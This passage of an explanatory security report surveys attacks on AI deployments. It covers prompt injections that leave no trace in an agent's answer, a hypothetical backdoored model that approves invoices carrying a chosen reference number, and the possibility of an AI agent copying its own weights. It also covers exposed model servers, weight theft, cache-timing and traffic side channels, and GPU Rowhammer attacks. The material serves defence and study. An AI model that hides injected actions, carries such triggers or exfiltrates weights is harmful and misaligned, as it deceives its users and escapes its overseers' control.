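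The person also depends on what the product shows them. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines successful injections that leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and finds that this depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. The researchers could deliberately cause this by planting text in a single tool response. Many products keep a record of every action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

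A warning helps the invoice assistant's approver more if it comes from the accounting software. The software can compare each draft with the vendor's record and interrupt the approver only when something important differs, such as the bank account. It can show the old and new account numbers side by side, with a phone number from the company's own files. The approver would see few warnings, and the supplier could not alter the warnings by rewriting the invoice.

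## Access to the system that runs the model

An attacker with access to the host system can directly reach the machine that stores the model's weights and runs the model. They may be able to read other people's prompts, copy the model or replace it, none of which an ordinary customer can do. If the company with the invoice assistant stops paying a provider and runs an open-weight model on its own server, it loses the provider's gateway, with its logins, rate limits and logs, so it has to protect the server itself.

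### Four grades of host access

The lowest grade is reaching an unprotected serving port, the numbered entrance through which other machines send requests to the software that runs the model. An attacker may also run their own code inside that software, read the weights, or change the weights or configuration. Each grade offers something different:

| Grade | What the attacker can learn | What they can prepare | What they can input |
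|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the port | Which models and software version are running, and how the models answer | Attacks, tested at the owner's expense | Whole prompts, and on some servers commands to add or delete models |
| Running code in the serving software | Other users' prompts and answers, and any keys in memory | A route into the rest of the network | Anything, including false answers to other users |
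| Reading the weights | Everything the model computes | Attacks of any kind, offline and without limit | Nothing, unless they also have a channel to the live product |
| Changing the weights or configuration | Little that reading does not already reveal | Hidden behavior that a chosen phrase sets off | New behavior for every user |

Attackers do not always gain these grades of access in order. Some serving programs let anyone who can connect to their port replace a model, and a flaw in one of them let strangers copy the weights without running any code.

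An attacker who copies the weights can avoid query monitoring by running the model on their own machine. They also no longer need a surrogate model or a noisy fine-tuning loss, because they can calculate exactly how the target responds to any change in its input.

A provider cannot take back a stolen model. It can retrain the version in its own products, which makes the stolen copy a less accurate guide to them, but the copy still works. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a thief could also run it without the safeguards its developer applies to the commercial service.

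### Exposed servers

Many people run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that installs with one command and has no built-in login. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how private Ollama servers end up on the public internet. A standard installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the official Docker image, a ready-made package for servers, accepts them from any network. Tutorials also often tell users to change the standard setting so that they can reach the model from another computer. In either case, anyone on the internet can use the model unless a firewall blocks the port.

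Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year. They found 10,473 on February 14, 2025, and 16,059 on February 13, 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, because about 770 new ones appeared each day and nearly as many disappeared. About a quarter of the addresses showed up on only one day, and a tenth on at least 90 days.

Other counts differ widely. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers, but that is also a running total, taken over 293 days, and a persistent core of 23,000 servers produced most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 10,600 in September 2025. More than a quarter of those were on other ports, so fewer than 8,000 were on Ollama's default port, where Xu and colleagues never counted fewer than 10,473. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives a figure of 300,000 without explaining how Cyera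 obtained it. The daily counts are the best guide to how many servers an attacker could reach at once, which is probably between 10,000 and 25,000.

Not all of these servers are useful to an attacker. Only about 1,500 of the 10,600 that Censys found answered either of two test prompts. Most exposed servers also run well-known public models, so the weights are not secret. An intruder mainly gains computing time at the owner's expense. SentinelLABS considers tool use the most serious risk, since 48% of the servers advertise it. However, this shows only that the model can write a tool call, not that the server is connected to a program that can carry it out.

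Owners rarely fix exposed servers. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues identified servers running a version older than the fix, then rechecked the same addresses at the end of the study. Owners had upgraded only 0.43 to 2.90% of these servers, and 30 to 65% had disappeared. The true upgrade rate may be somewhat higher, because a server that was upgraded and changed address at the same time would count as a disappearance. The share of all servers with outdated software still often fell, because new servers tended to run newer versions. Cloud companies could do more than individual owners by warning customers or blocking the port by default. Ten of these companies host nearly half of the exposed servers, weighted by how long each server stayed online.

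The Ollama flaw that Cyera described in May 2026 shows why an open port is dangerous even when the model is public. A stranger could upload a model file whose stated size was larger than the data it contained. Ollama then read past the end of the data and copied the memory that followed into a new model, which the stranger could have the server send to them. The leaked memory could include users' messages, system prompts and API keys. Cyera gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The fix makes Ollama compare the stated size with the actual size before it reads anything. Owners of exposed servers should also replace their keys, since stolen keys can still work after the update.

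### Flaws in serving software

Organizations with more traffic use programs such as vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's Triton, which serve many users efficiently. These programs are large, and an error in one part can give an outsider control of the whole server.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for running AI models, which the security company reported to NVIDIA in May 2025. Triton passes data between two of its components through a private area of memory. A very large request could make it return an error message containing that area's name. Triton also lets customers name an area of memory for their inputs and outputs, which is faster than sending data over the network, but it did not check whether the area belonged to them. An attacker could therefore submit the private area's name, then read and change Triton's internal data. Wiz says this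 could lead to full control of the server, which would let an attacker steal models, read users' data or alter answers. Wiz did not publish the last steps of the attack. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07, released that August.

An attack on vLLM could also begin with an error message. Operating systems place a program's data at random locations in memory so that attackers can't predict where it is. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error that contained a memory address. This reduced the number of locations an attacker had to try from about 4 billion to about eight. A second flaw, in the software that decodes video, then let the attacker run code.

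GCVE's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026) says that vLLM requires no login by default and that setting an API key did not stop the attack. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. But according to GitLab, it affected only servers with a video model. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. A server can avoid leaking internal details through error messages by returning a plain message and keeping the details in its own log.

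A flaw in SGLang exposed model weights directly. Large models run on several machines, which need a fast way to send weights to one another. In July 2026, CERT/CC, which had earlier warned about Cylance's software, reported that a stranger could start such a transfer and receive all the weights if the operator had set no API key. Another of the six flaws returned the server's API keys to anyone who requested its settings, if the operator had protected only the administrator's functions. CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate a fix with SGLang's developers, and none was available when it published the warning. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* says that a later update fixes the flaws.

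The usual severity scores do not measure how much harm a flaw could do to a model's owner. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) lists the weight-copying flaw at 7.5 out of 10. The main flaw in Wiz's chain scored 8.1. Two other Triton flaws each scored 9.8, and Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes them as able to crash the service. A crash may well be worse than a copy for someone running a free public model, but a company that spent heavily on training would probably be hurt more by the copy.

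All of these attacks require a way to send requests to the server. CERT/CC recommends keeping the port off untrusted networks, separating the server from other systems and switching off unused functions. That would stop a stranger on the internet, but the vLLM attack needed only a video link in an otherwise normal request. If a product passes its users' video links to the model, an ordinary user might be able to carry out the attack.

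### Model files that run code

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as the model's numbers. Python runs those instructions as it opens the file, so anyone who publishes such a file can run code on the servers that load it, without connecting to them.

Developers have tried to make pickle files safer, with mixed results. One part of SGLang checked each file against a list of forbidden operations, but CERT/CC reports that the list was incomplete. A list of permitted operations is safer, because anything its author forgot stays blocked. Another part of SGLang could fall back to opening files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the protection switched off. SGLang's developers have begun replacing pickle with a format that holds only data. Safetensors, now a common format for weights, was also designed to avoid pickle's security risks.

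A server's settings can also disable a safety check by accident. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, whose developers wrote a safety check as an "assert" statement, which programmers normally use to catch their own mistakes. Python skips these statements in its optimized mode, so a malicious model from Hugging Face could run code on servers that used this mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw.

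A data-only format does not help if the program that reads the file handles it unsafely. The Ollama leak used a file in GGUF, a standard format for storing weights. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a flaw in SGLang, with a severity of 9.8, that let an attacker use a GGUF file to run commands on the server.

A file with no harmful code may still contain a harmful model. Someone could train the company's open-weight model to approve any invoice with a certain reference number and then publish the altered weights under a familiar name. A scanner that looks for harmful code would not detect the change. The company can check that the file's digital fingerprint matches the one the original developer published, but this only shows that nobody changed the file after the developer published it, so the company still has to trust the developer.

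### Models on the user's own device

Many models run on phones, in browsers, or inside vehicles and cameras. This saves the developer the cost of a server and keeps the user's data on the device. It also means that the owner of the host system may be an attacker.

The developer can encrypt the model, as Cylance did, but the device has to decrypt it to use it. Someone who controls the device can look for the key in the program or wait until the decrypted weights are in memory. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. About 41% of those did not protect their models, so anyone could copy them from the installation file. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps by watching the apps run. These figures are several years old,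 and phones now run much larger models, but encryption alone still cannot keep a model from someone who controls the phone.

An attacker who extracts a model can prepare an attack in private. In August 2021, a developer extracted NeuralHash, a model in Apple's operating systems that turns a picture into a short code. Apple planned to compare the codes of users' photos with those of known abuse images. Other people quickly used the extracted model to make unrelated pictures with identical codes. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such false matches. The secret check is sensible because an attacker cannot practice offline against a model they don't have.

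A model that runs in a browser is even easier to copy, because the website sends the model file to every visitor. The weights in cars and cameras are usually harder to reach, but a skilled owner can still get to them. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin took control of the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot by briefly lowering the voltage to its processor, which let them extract code and data from it.

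A developer can keep part of the model, or the final decision, on a server, but the product then needs a network connection and responds more slowly. That may be unacceptable for a car that has to brake or a camera in a remote place. In these cases it is safest to assume that attackers will obtain the model, and to leave secrets out of it.

### How well developers protect their weights

RAND, an American research organization, asked in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* what it would take to keep the weights of the most advanced models from thieves. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them. RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should withstand:

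| Level | Attacker | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

The *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the rating is right, ordinary criminals would probably fail to steal these companies' model weights, but a determined state might succeed.

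The companies' replies do not contradict this. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needs more investment and cooperation with the government, while OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection. Anthropic had already set itself a similar limit in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 with the aim of stopping most criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

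Better protection would slow the companies down, because researchers work with the weights every day and each restriction on access makes experiments harder. A company that accepts these delays may fall behind a rival that does not. Experts who spoke to the *Financial Times* called for closer cooperation with the US government, which has specialist expertise and classified intelligence about what foreign attackers can do. A commentary by attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argues that models a company uses only internally need protection against at least the attackers in RAND's level 4. That seems right, because a company's strongest model is often one it has not released.

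Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the safeguards against misbehavior by the company's own models. An AI agent working inside the company could in principle copy weights, as a human employee could.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a large model gives its owner an advantage over a thief. A fictional model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it out of the data center is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

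| Speed of outgoing data | Time to send the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

If a company limits how fast data can leave its systems, stealing a model's weights can take months instead of minutes, which gives the company more time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind.

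The limit cannot be lower than the traffic the company needs to serve its customers. If the service produces a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, its answers alone take up 32 megabits per second. Replacing all of that traffic with weights would take a thief less than three days, though customers would notice at once. Hiding the weights in 1% of it would take about 290 days. Rounding the weights to four bits each would halve these times. This usually reduces quality somewhat, but evidently not too much, since 72% of the number formats that SentinelLABS observed on exposed servers were four-bit.

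The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so companies also have to control who can enter and which machines can copy the weights. The limit also does little to protect ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a short conversation can give away some of the methods behind a model.

### Confidential computing

Companies usually encrypt a model's weights when they store or send them, but the weights are vulnerable during use, when they have to be readable in memory. Confidential computing protects them at this stage. The processor encrypts a program's memory and blocks all outside access to it, including by the machine's administrator and operating system. A developer could then run a model in someone else's data center without letting the data center's owner read the weights.

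The developer needs proof that a distant machine really works this way. That proof is called attestation:

1. The developer sends the machine a fresh random number, so that it cannot reuse an old proof.
2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software that has started inside the protected area.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has vouched for.
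4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved.
5. If both are correct, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

This protection slows recent hardware only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI, and found that the protection reduced speed by less than 7% for most typical requests to a language model. The loss came mainly from encrypting data moving between the main processor and the AI processor, so it almost vanished for large models and long texts, where calculation takes most of the time.

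Customers could use the same method to hide their prompts from a provider, but only if the provider offers it. Zhou and colleagues found that customers on their own could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

Attestation also does not verify that the approved software is secure. A server running a vulnerable version of SGLang would pass the check because its fingerprint would match the expected one, and a stranger could still make it send out the weights. Confidential computing keeps out the owner of the machine, but vulnerabilities in the serving software still need to be fixed.

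### The TEE.fail attack

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat this protection. They called the attack TEE.fail, after "trusted execution environment" (TEE), the technical name for the protected area. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through.

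The recordings were useful because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data written to the same place in memory always looks the same in encrypted form. The researchers worked out the secret signing key by watching for repeated patterns while the processor signed something, and they did this on server processors from both Intel and AMD.

With that key, an attacker can run the software on an unprotected machine and forge an attestation, a signed statement that the machine is protected. A developer who trusts the attestation will then send the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that the forgery also undermines the protection of NVIDIA's AI processors, because these rely on the main processor to attest to part of the system.

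Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. That answer is fair for a developer that keeps its servers in its own guarded building, where few people could install such a device. It is much less satisfactory for a developer that rents machines abroad or installs its model at a customer's site, because the people with physical access may be the ones it wants to keep out. That developer still has to rely on locks, cameras and contracts.

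### Known thefts

As of early December 2026, no developer had publicly confirmed that an intruder had stolen the weights of one of its leading models. The *Financial Times* report describes weak defenses but no theft.

Weights have also leaked without a break-in, after companies gave them to outsiders. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral said an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it.

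The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, through a supplier's systems. Anthropic spoke only of access, which does not mean the users had the model's weights. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026 as part of security testing and reached its private code.

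The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. A state that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to use it in secret, and the developer might not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place.

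## What neighbours and network observers can learn or alter

An attacker close to a machine or its traffic can learn about a model or its users without breaking into the host system or seeing the victim's answers. They do this by reading a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, message size, power use or another by-product of computation. In one case, they can also alter the victim's model.

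| Attacker's position | What they need | What they may get |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of the same API | An account and a clock | Confirmation of a guess about someone else's prompt |
| On the network path | A view of the encrypted traffic | The topic of a conversation, or parts of an answer |
| Next to the device | Equipment that records electromagnetic radiation | The model's design, and sometimes its weights |
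| Customer of the same graphics processor | Permission to run their own programs on it | A damaged model, or access to other customers' data |

Zhou and colleagues class both the API customer and the network watcher as "side-channel observers" and treat the separation between customers on a shared machine as its own security boundary.

### How a cache confirms a guess

The reuse of stored intermediate results for prompts with the same beginning is called prompt caching. It works block by block:

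1. The serving software divides a prompt into blocks of, say, 16 tokens. It calculates a short code for each block from the block's tokens and the previous block's code.
2. It stores the intermediate results under these codes.
3. When another prompt arrives, the software calculates its codes in the same way and looks for matches, starting with the first block.
4. It reuses the results for every matching block and calculates only the rest, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

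*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that the codes depend on the text and not on who sent it. If all customers share one cache, one customer's prompt speeds up the processing of matching prompts from the others.

Suppose every prompt from the invoice assistant begins with the same instructions, followed by an invoice. A rival printer knows the instructions, has seen a draft of the invoice, and wants to know whether the company received it. The rival sends the instructions and the draft to the same provider and measures the time to the first token. If the answer starts unusually fast, the company has probably sent that invoice to the model recently. *Mirage* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which the attacker adds each guess to a known beginning and looks for the fast response.

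The match has to be exact from the first token, so a stolen system prompt with the right meaning but different wording is useless here. With 16-token blocks, a guess that gets one token in a block wrong saves no time on that block.

### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They wrote prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no other customer would have sent. In one procedure, a first account sent such a prompt, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. In the other, an account sent a completely new prompt, which could not be in any cache. They limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to the first token.

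Network delays vary, so one fast response is weak evidence of caching. The researchers collected 250 response times from each procedure and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the time limit at which the two groups differ most in the share of responses that have arrived. If 70% of one group arrives within 0.3 seconds but only 20% of the other, the gap is 50 percentage points. The researchers required a gap so large that, without caching, chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. A gap of 30 points meets that standard. A test of a chat model cost less than $10.

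Timing tests detected prompt caching at eight providers. At seven of these (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), one customer's prompt could speed up the response to an unrelated customer's prompt. At OpenAI and Azure, this applied to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared a cache only within an organization, as the companies' documentation stated. Eight is a minimum, because DeepSeek also cached prompts but its response times did not show it.

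Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that OpenAI's embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The cache worked for prompts that shared a beginning but had different endings. A model can reuse results for a shared beginning only if later tokens do not affect those results. This is true of decoder-only models, the usual design for chatbots, but not of encoders, in which every token affects every other.

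Reading a stranger's prompt this way is much harder than confirming a guess. Gu and colleagues tried to extract prompts one token at a time and failed. One more cached token saved too little time to detect reliably, and one wrong token makes every later guess useless. Repeating a measurement does not help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. Their accuracy was no better than chance on short prompts.

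*CacheSolidarity* (2026) likewise finds that the leak is easier to exploit in some settings than in others, depending on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware, though Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on the one service where they varied it. The realistic danger is that an attacker who already has a long text could learn whether someone else has used it.

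### What separate caches cost

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem. Some stopped sharing caches between organizations, and some updated their documentation. One simple way to keep customers' caches separate is to include the customer's identity in the code for the first block. Each later code depends on the one before it, so no codes match across customers.

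Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the savings, because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. People who use the same product do so more often. If 1,000 employees use an assistant with a 2,000-token system prompt, giving each employee a separate cache means the model processes 2 million tokens of system prompt instead of 2,000. Most companies can reasonably share a cache among their staff, but a chief executive who asks about a planned takeover may want a separate one.

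A provider could instead delay its fast responses so that they take as long as slow ones. It would still save computing time, but customers would lose the speed. The delay might not hide every sign of caching. OpenAI's embedding model returned very slightly different numbers when it seemed to be using the cache, possibly because the cache stored its contents less precisely.

### Message sizes in encrypted traffic

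An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can watch a user's traffic but cannot read it, because chatbots encrypt their messages. However, the usual encryption only adds a constant to each message's length. Many chatbots stream their answers one token at a time. If the invoice assistant sends "The", " invoice", " is" and " overdue" as separate messages, an observer can work out that the tokens have 3, 8, 3 and 8 characters, counting spaces.

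Many sentences fit any such pattern of lengths, but some are far more likely than others. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn sequences of lengths into likely sentences, accurately reconstructing 29% of an assistant's responses and inferring the topic of 55%. The attack worked against ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Cloudflare, which also hosts models, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

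In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried only to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. Such detection can work even when a provider sends several tokens in each message. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the money laundering questions from the others by the size and timing of the encrypted messages.

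Each classifier's score reflects both precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that get flagged. A perfect score is 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%.

Mass surveillance is harder, because very few conversations are about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target among 10,000 other conversations, and estimated that for the same 17 models, a classifier could find a fifth of the targets with no false alarms. But their sample is too small to show that there would be no false alarms. Even if none of 11,716 unrelated conversations raised one, the true rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or about 0.026%, by the usual 95% bound. At that rate, the classifier would raise 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations and make an average of 0.2 correct detections.

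McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about the projection. But their classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations. The attack is therefore more plausible as a way to choose people for closer investigation than as a way to prove what any of them asked.

### Padding, batching and fake messages

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which remained unusually easy to attack:

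| Defense | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that test. At 50 tokens a second, groups of five would delay the first token of each group by less than a tenth of a second. Larger groups hide more, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 tokens at a time, was among the hardest models to attack. At the same speed, though, groups that large would make users wait over a second for each piece of text.

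Random padding hides the sizes of messages but not their timing. A provider could pad every message to the same size and send messages at a constant rate, which protects well but wastes bandwidth and slows the answers. A product that doesn't need streaming can send the whole answer at once, so an observer learns only its total length and how long it took.

OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and some never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think that random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, although a better classifier could change that.

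### Radiation from the chip

A chip's electromagnetic radiation varies with the calculations it performs. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) used this radiation to tell apart 15 common image-recognition networks running on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes protection for Google's Edge TPU, an AI chip for such devices. The paper cites TPUXtract, an attack that targets a model's hyperparameters, which are design choices such as the number and size of its layers.

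*BarraCUDA* (2023) shows that an attacker who knows a model's design can also recover its weights on the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano. A chip cannot add up a long list of products in one step, so it multiplies some inputs by their weights, stores the partial sum and continues. An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous sum can exploit this by trying every possible value of the next weight, predicting how the radiation would vary for each, and keeping the value whose predictions best match the recordings.

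This makes the search manageable by letting the attacker solve for the weights one at a time. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so ten weights take 2,560 guesses. Guessing all ten together would take 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴.

The attacker has to get close to the device, record its radiation while it runs and know what inputs it received. After learning of *BarraCUDA*, Nvidia advised preventing physical access. That is easy enough in a guarded server room but impossible for a camera that anyone can buy. The camera's owner may find it simpler to copy the weights from its memory, so measuring radiation is most useful when the hardware prevents such copying. None of these experiments attacked a large language model in a data center, where an outsider would struggle to get near the chip and many customers' requests run at once.

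### Flipping bits in shared memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in closely packed rows. Repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit there flips, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker can use it to change data they have no permission to access. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

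In their experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the same Nvidia A6000, which is common in workstations and also available from cloud companies. The attacker only needed to be able to run programs on the card, without special permissions or equipment. The researchers found eight bits that they could flip. To place a victim's model on one of them, the attacker reserved the memory around the bit and released it just before the victim's program asked for space. The attacker then hammered the neighboring rows.

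Flipping one bit can ruin a model. In the 16-bit format that the victim's models used, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. The attacker could not choose which weight to hit, but usually found a damaging one within eight attempts. The victim would soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong, so this version of the attack suits sabotage better than quiet manipulation.

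The attack worked only because the card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Switching it on slowed AI programs by 3 to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud companies that rented out cards of this family with ECC off by default. The GPUBreach attack flips bits in the tables that record which memory each program may use, so the attacker can read as well as damage other customers' data, including model weights.

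ECC is still worth using, but it no longer stops every attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that flips so many bits that two or three sometimes fall within one protected group. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one crash an hour and, after about four days of preparation, took over the host system. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports such takeovers with ECC on for four types of card, but the researchers could switch ECC on only for the A6000. They found no flips on the tested cards that use HBM, the type of memory in Nvidia's A100 and H100 server processors.

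According to OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, Nvidia now recommends combining ECC with controls on which parts of the host's memory the GPU can reach. Nvidia also advises operators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. These measures limit the damage and help reveal an attack in progress, but a complete fix requires different hardware.

Ordinary API customers cannot run their own programs on the provider's GPUs, so Rowhammer mainly threatens organizations that rent part of a GPU or let strangers run code on one. Sims noted in 2026 that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research (*New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*).

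*GPUThor* advises cloud companies not to share a GPU among customers who don't trust one another. Four customers who each need a quarter of a GPU would then take up four GPUs instead of one. Some Nvidia server GPUs offer a cheaper option, which is to divide the memory so that two customers' data are never in the same bank. This blocks the tampering in *GPUHammer*. A company that rents a whole GPU for its invoice assistant doesn't have to worry about neighbours, but an untrusted program that the company itself runs on that GPU could still hammer the memory.

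## How the channels combine, and who can close each one

Real attacks often involve more than one access channel, and a middleman or a stolen password can make it hard to tell which one an attacker is using. The channel depends on what the attacker can observe, send or alter, so the same system can offer different channels to its owner, its users and strangers. If the attacker uses someone else's account, that person is billed and appears in the records.

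### Models inside and behind phone apps

Suppose a photo app stores its model on the user's phone. A user who copies the weights from the phone is using the host channel, even though the app is an AI-enabled product. A stranger who sends the user a picture can reach the same model only through the picture's content.

Other apps send each request to a model on a distant server. The phone's owner can't copy that model, but can read the traffic leaving the phone. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this traffic for 444 iPhone apps and reported that 282 exposed a way to use the developer's access to a model. Of these, 48% sent temporary tokens that someone else could reuse, 33% relied on a server that answered anyone, and 19% sent the API key itself. The researchers confirmed that 146 of the 282 were fully exploitable. A user of such an app can become an API caller at the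 developer's expense.

Developers can fix this by keeping the key on their own server and having the server check who is asking and limit each user's requests. Three months after Gao and colleagues warned the developers, only 28% of the apps showed signs of having been fixed. Some of the "temporary" tokens were valid for up to 100 years. Developers can't secure an open server by cancelling a key, because it doesn't require one.

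A user can also automate a product without finding a key. One project, Chipotlai Max, turned the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a model for coding tools. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into independent APIs. They traced 1,588 routes from these projects to models, and 83.2% of them imitated the requests that a product's own web page or app sends.

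This is still the product channel, because the developer may add a hidden prompt or restrict the choice of model. But a program can send thousands of queries where a person would type a few. On 19.1% of the routes, the project could choose or rotate among several accounts, each with its own free allowance. Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could examine, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of these practices. Such terms give a company grounds to close an account, but its server has to detect the abuse first.

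### Stolen API keys

Someone who steals an API key uses the API channel and sees only as much of the model as a paying customer does. The provider bills the victim and records the use under the victim's account. MITRE classifies the theft itself under a separate tactic, Credential Access. Depending on its permissions, the key may also give the thief access to the victim's fine-tuned models and stored files, which a new account would not.

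GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Some keys leak through products. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that over 80% of the applications tested leaked their system prompts, and that 1.6% of the leaks included access secrets. The developer of one popular travel planner had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt.

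Other people use leaked keys heavily. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) leaked an OpenAI key as an experiment, and other people soon used it for 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A key's owner can cancel it and set a spending limit, though a low limit may also shut down the owner's product on a busy day. The provider can warn the owner when someone uses the key from a new place.

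### A restricted model reached through a contractor

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment.

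The group could query the model, so it had either API or product access, depending on the contractor's interface. Anthropic could therefore end that access by canceling the credentials.

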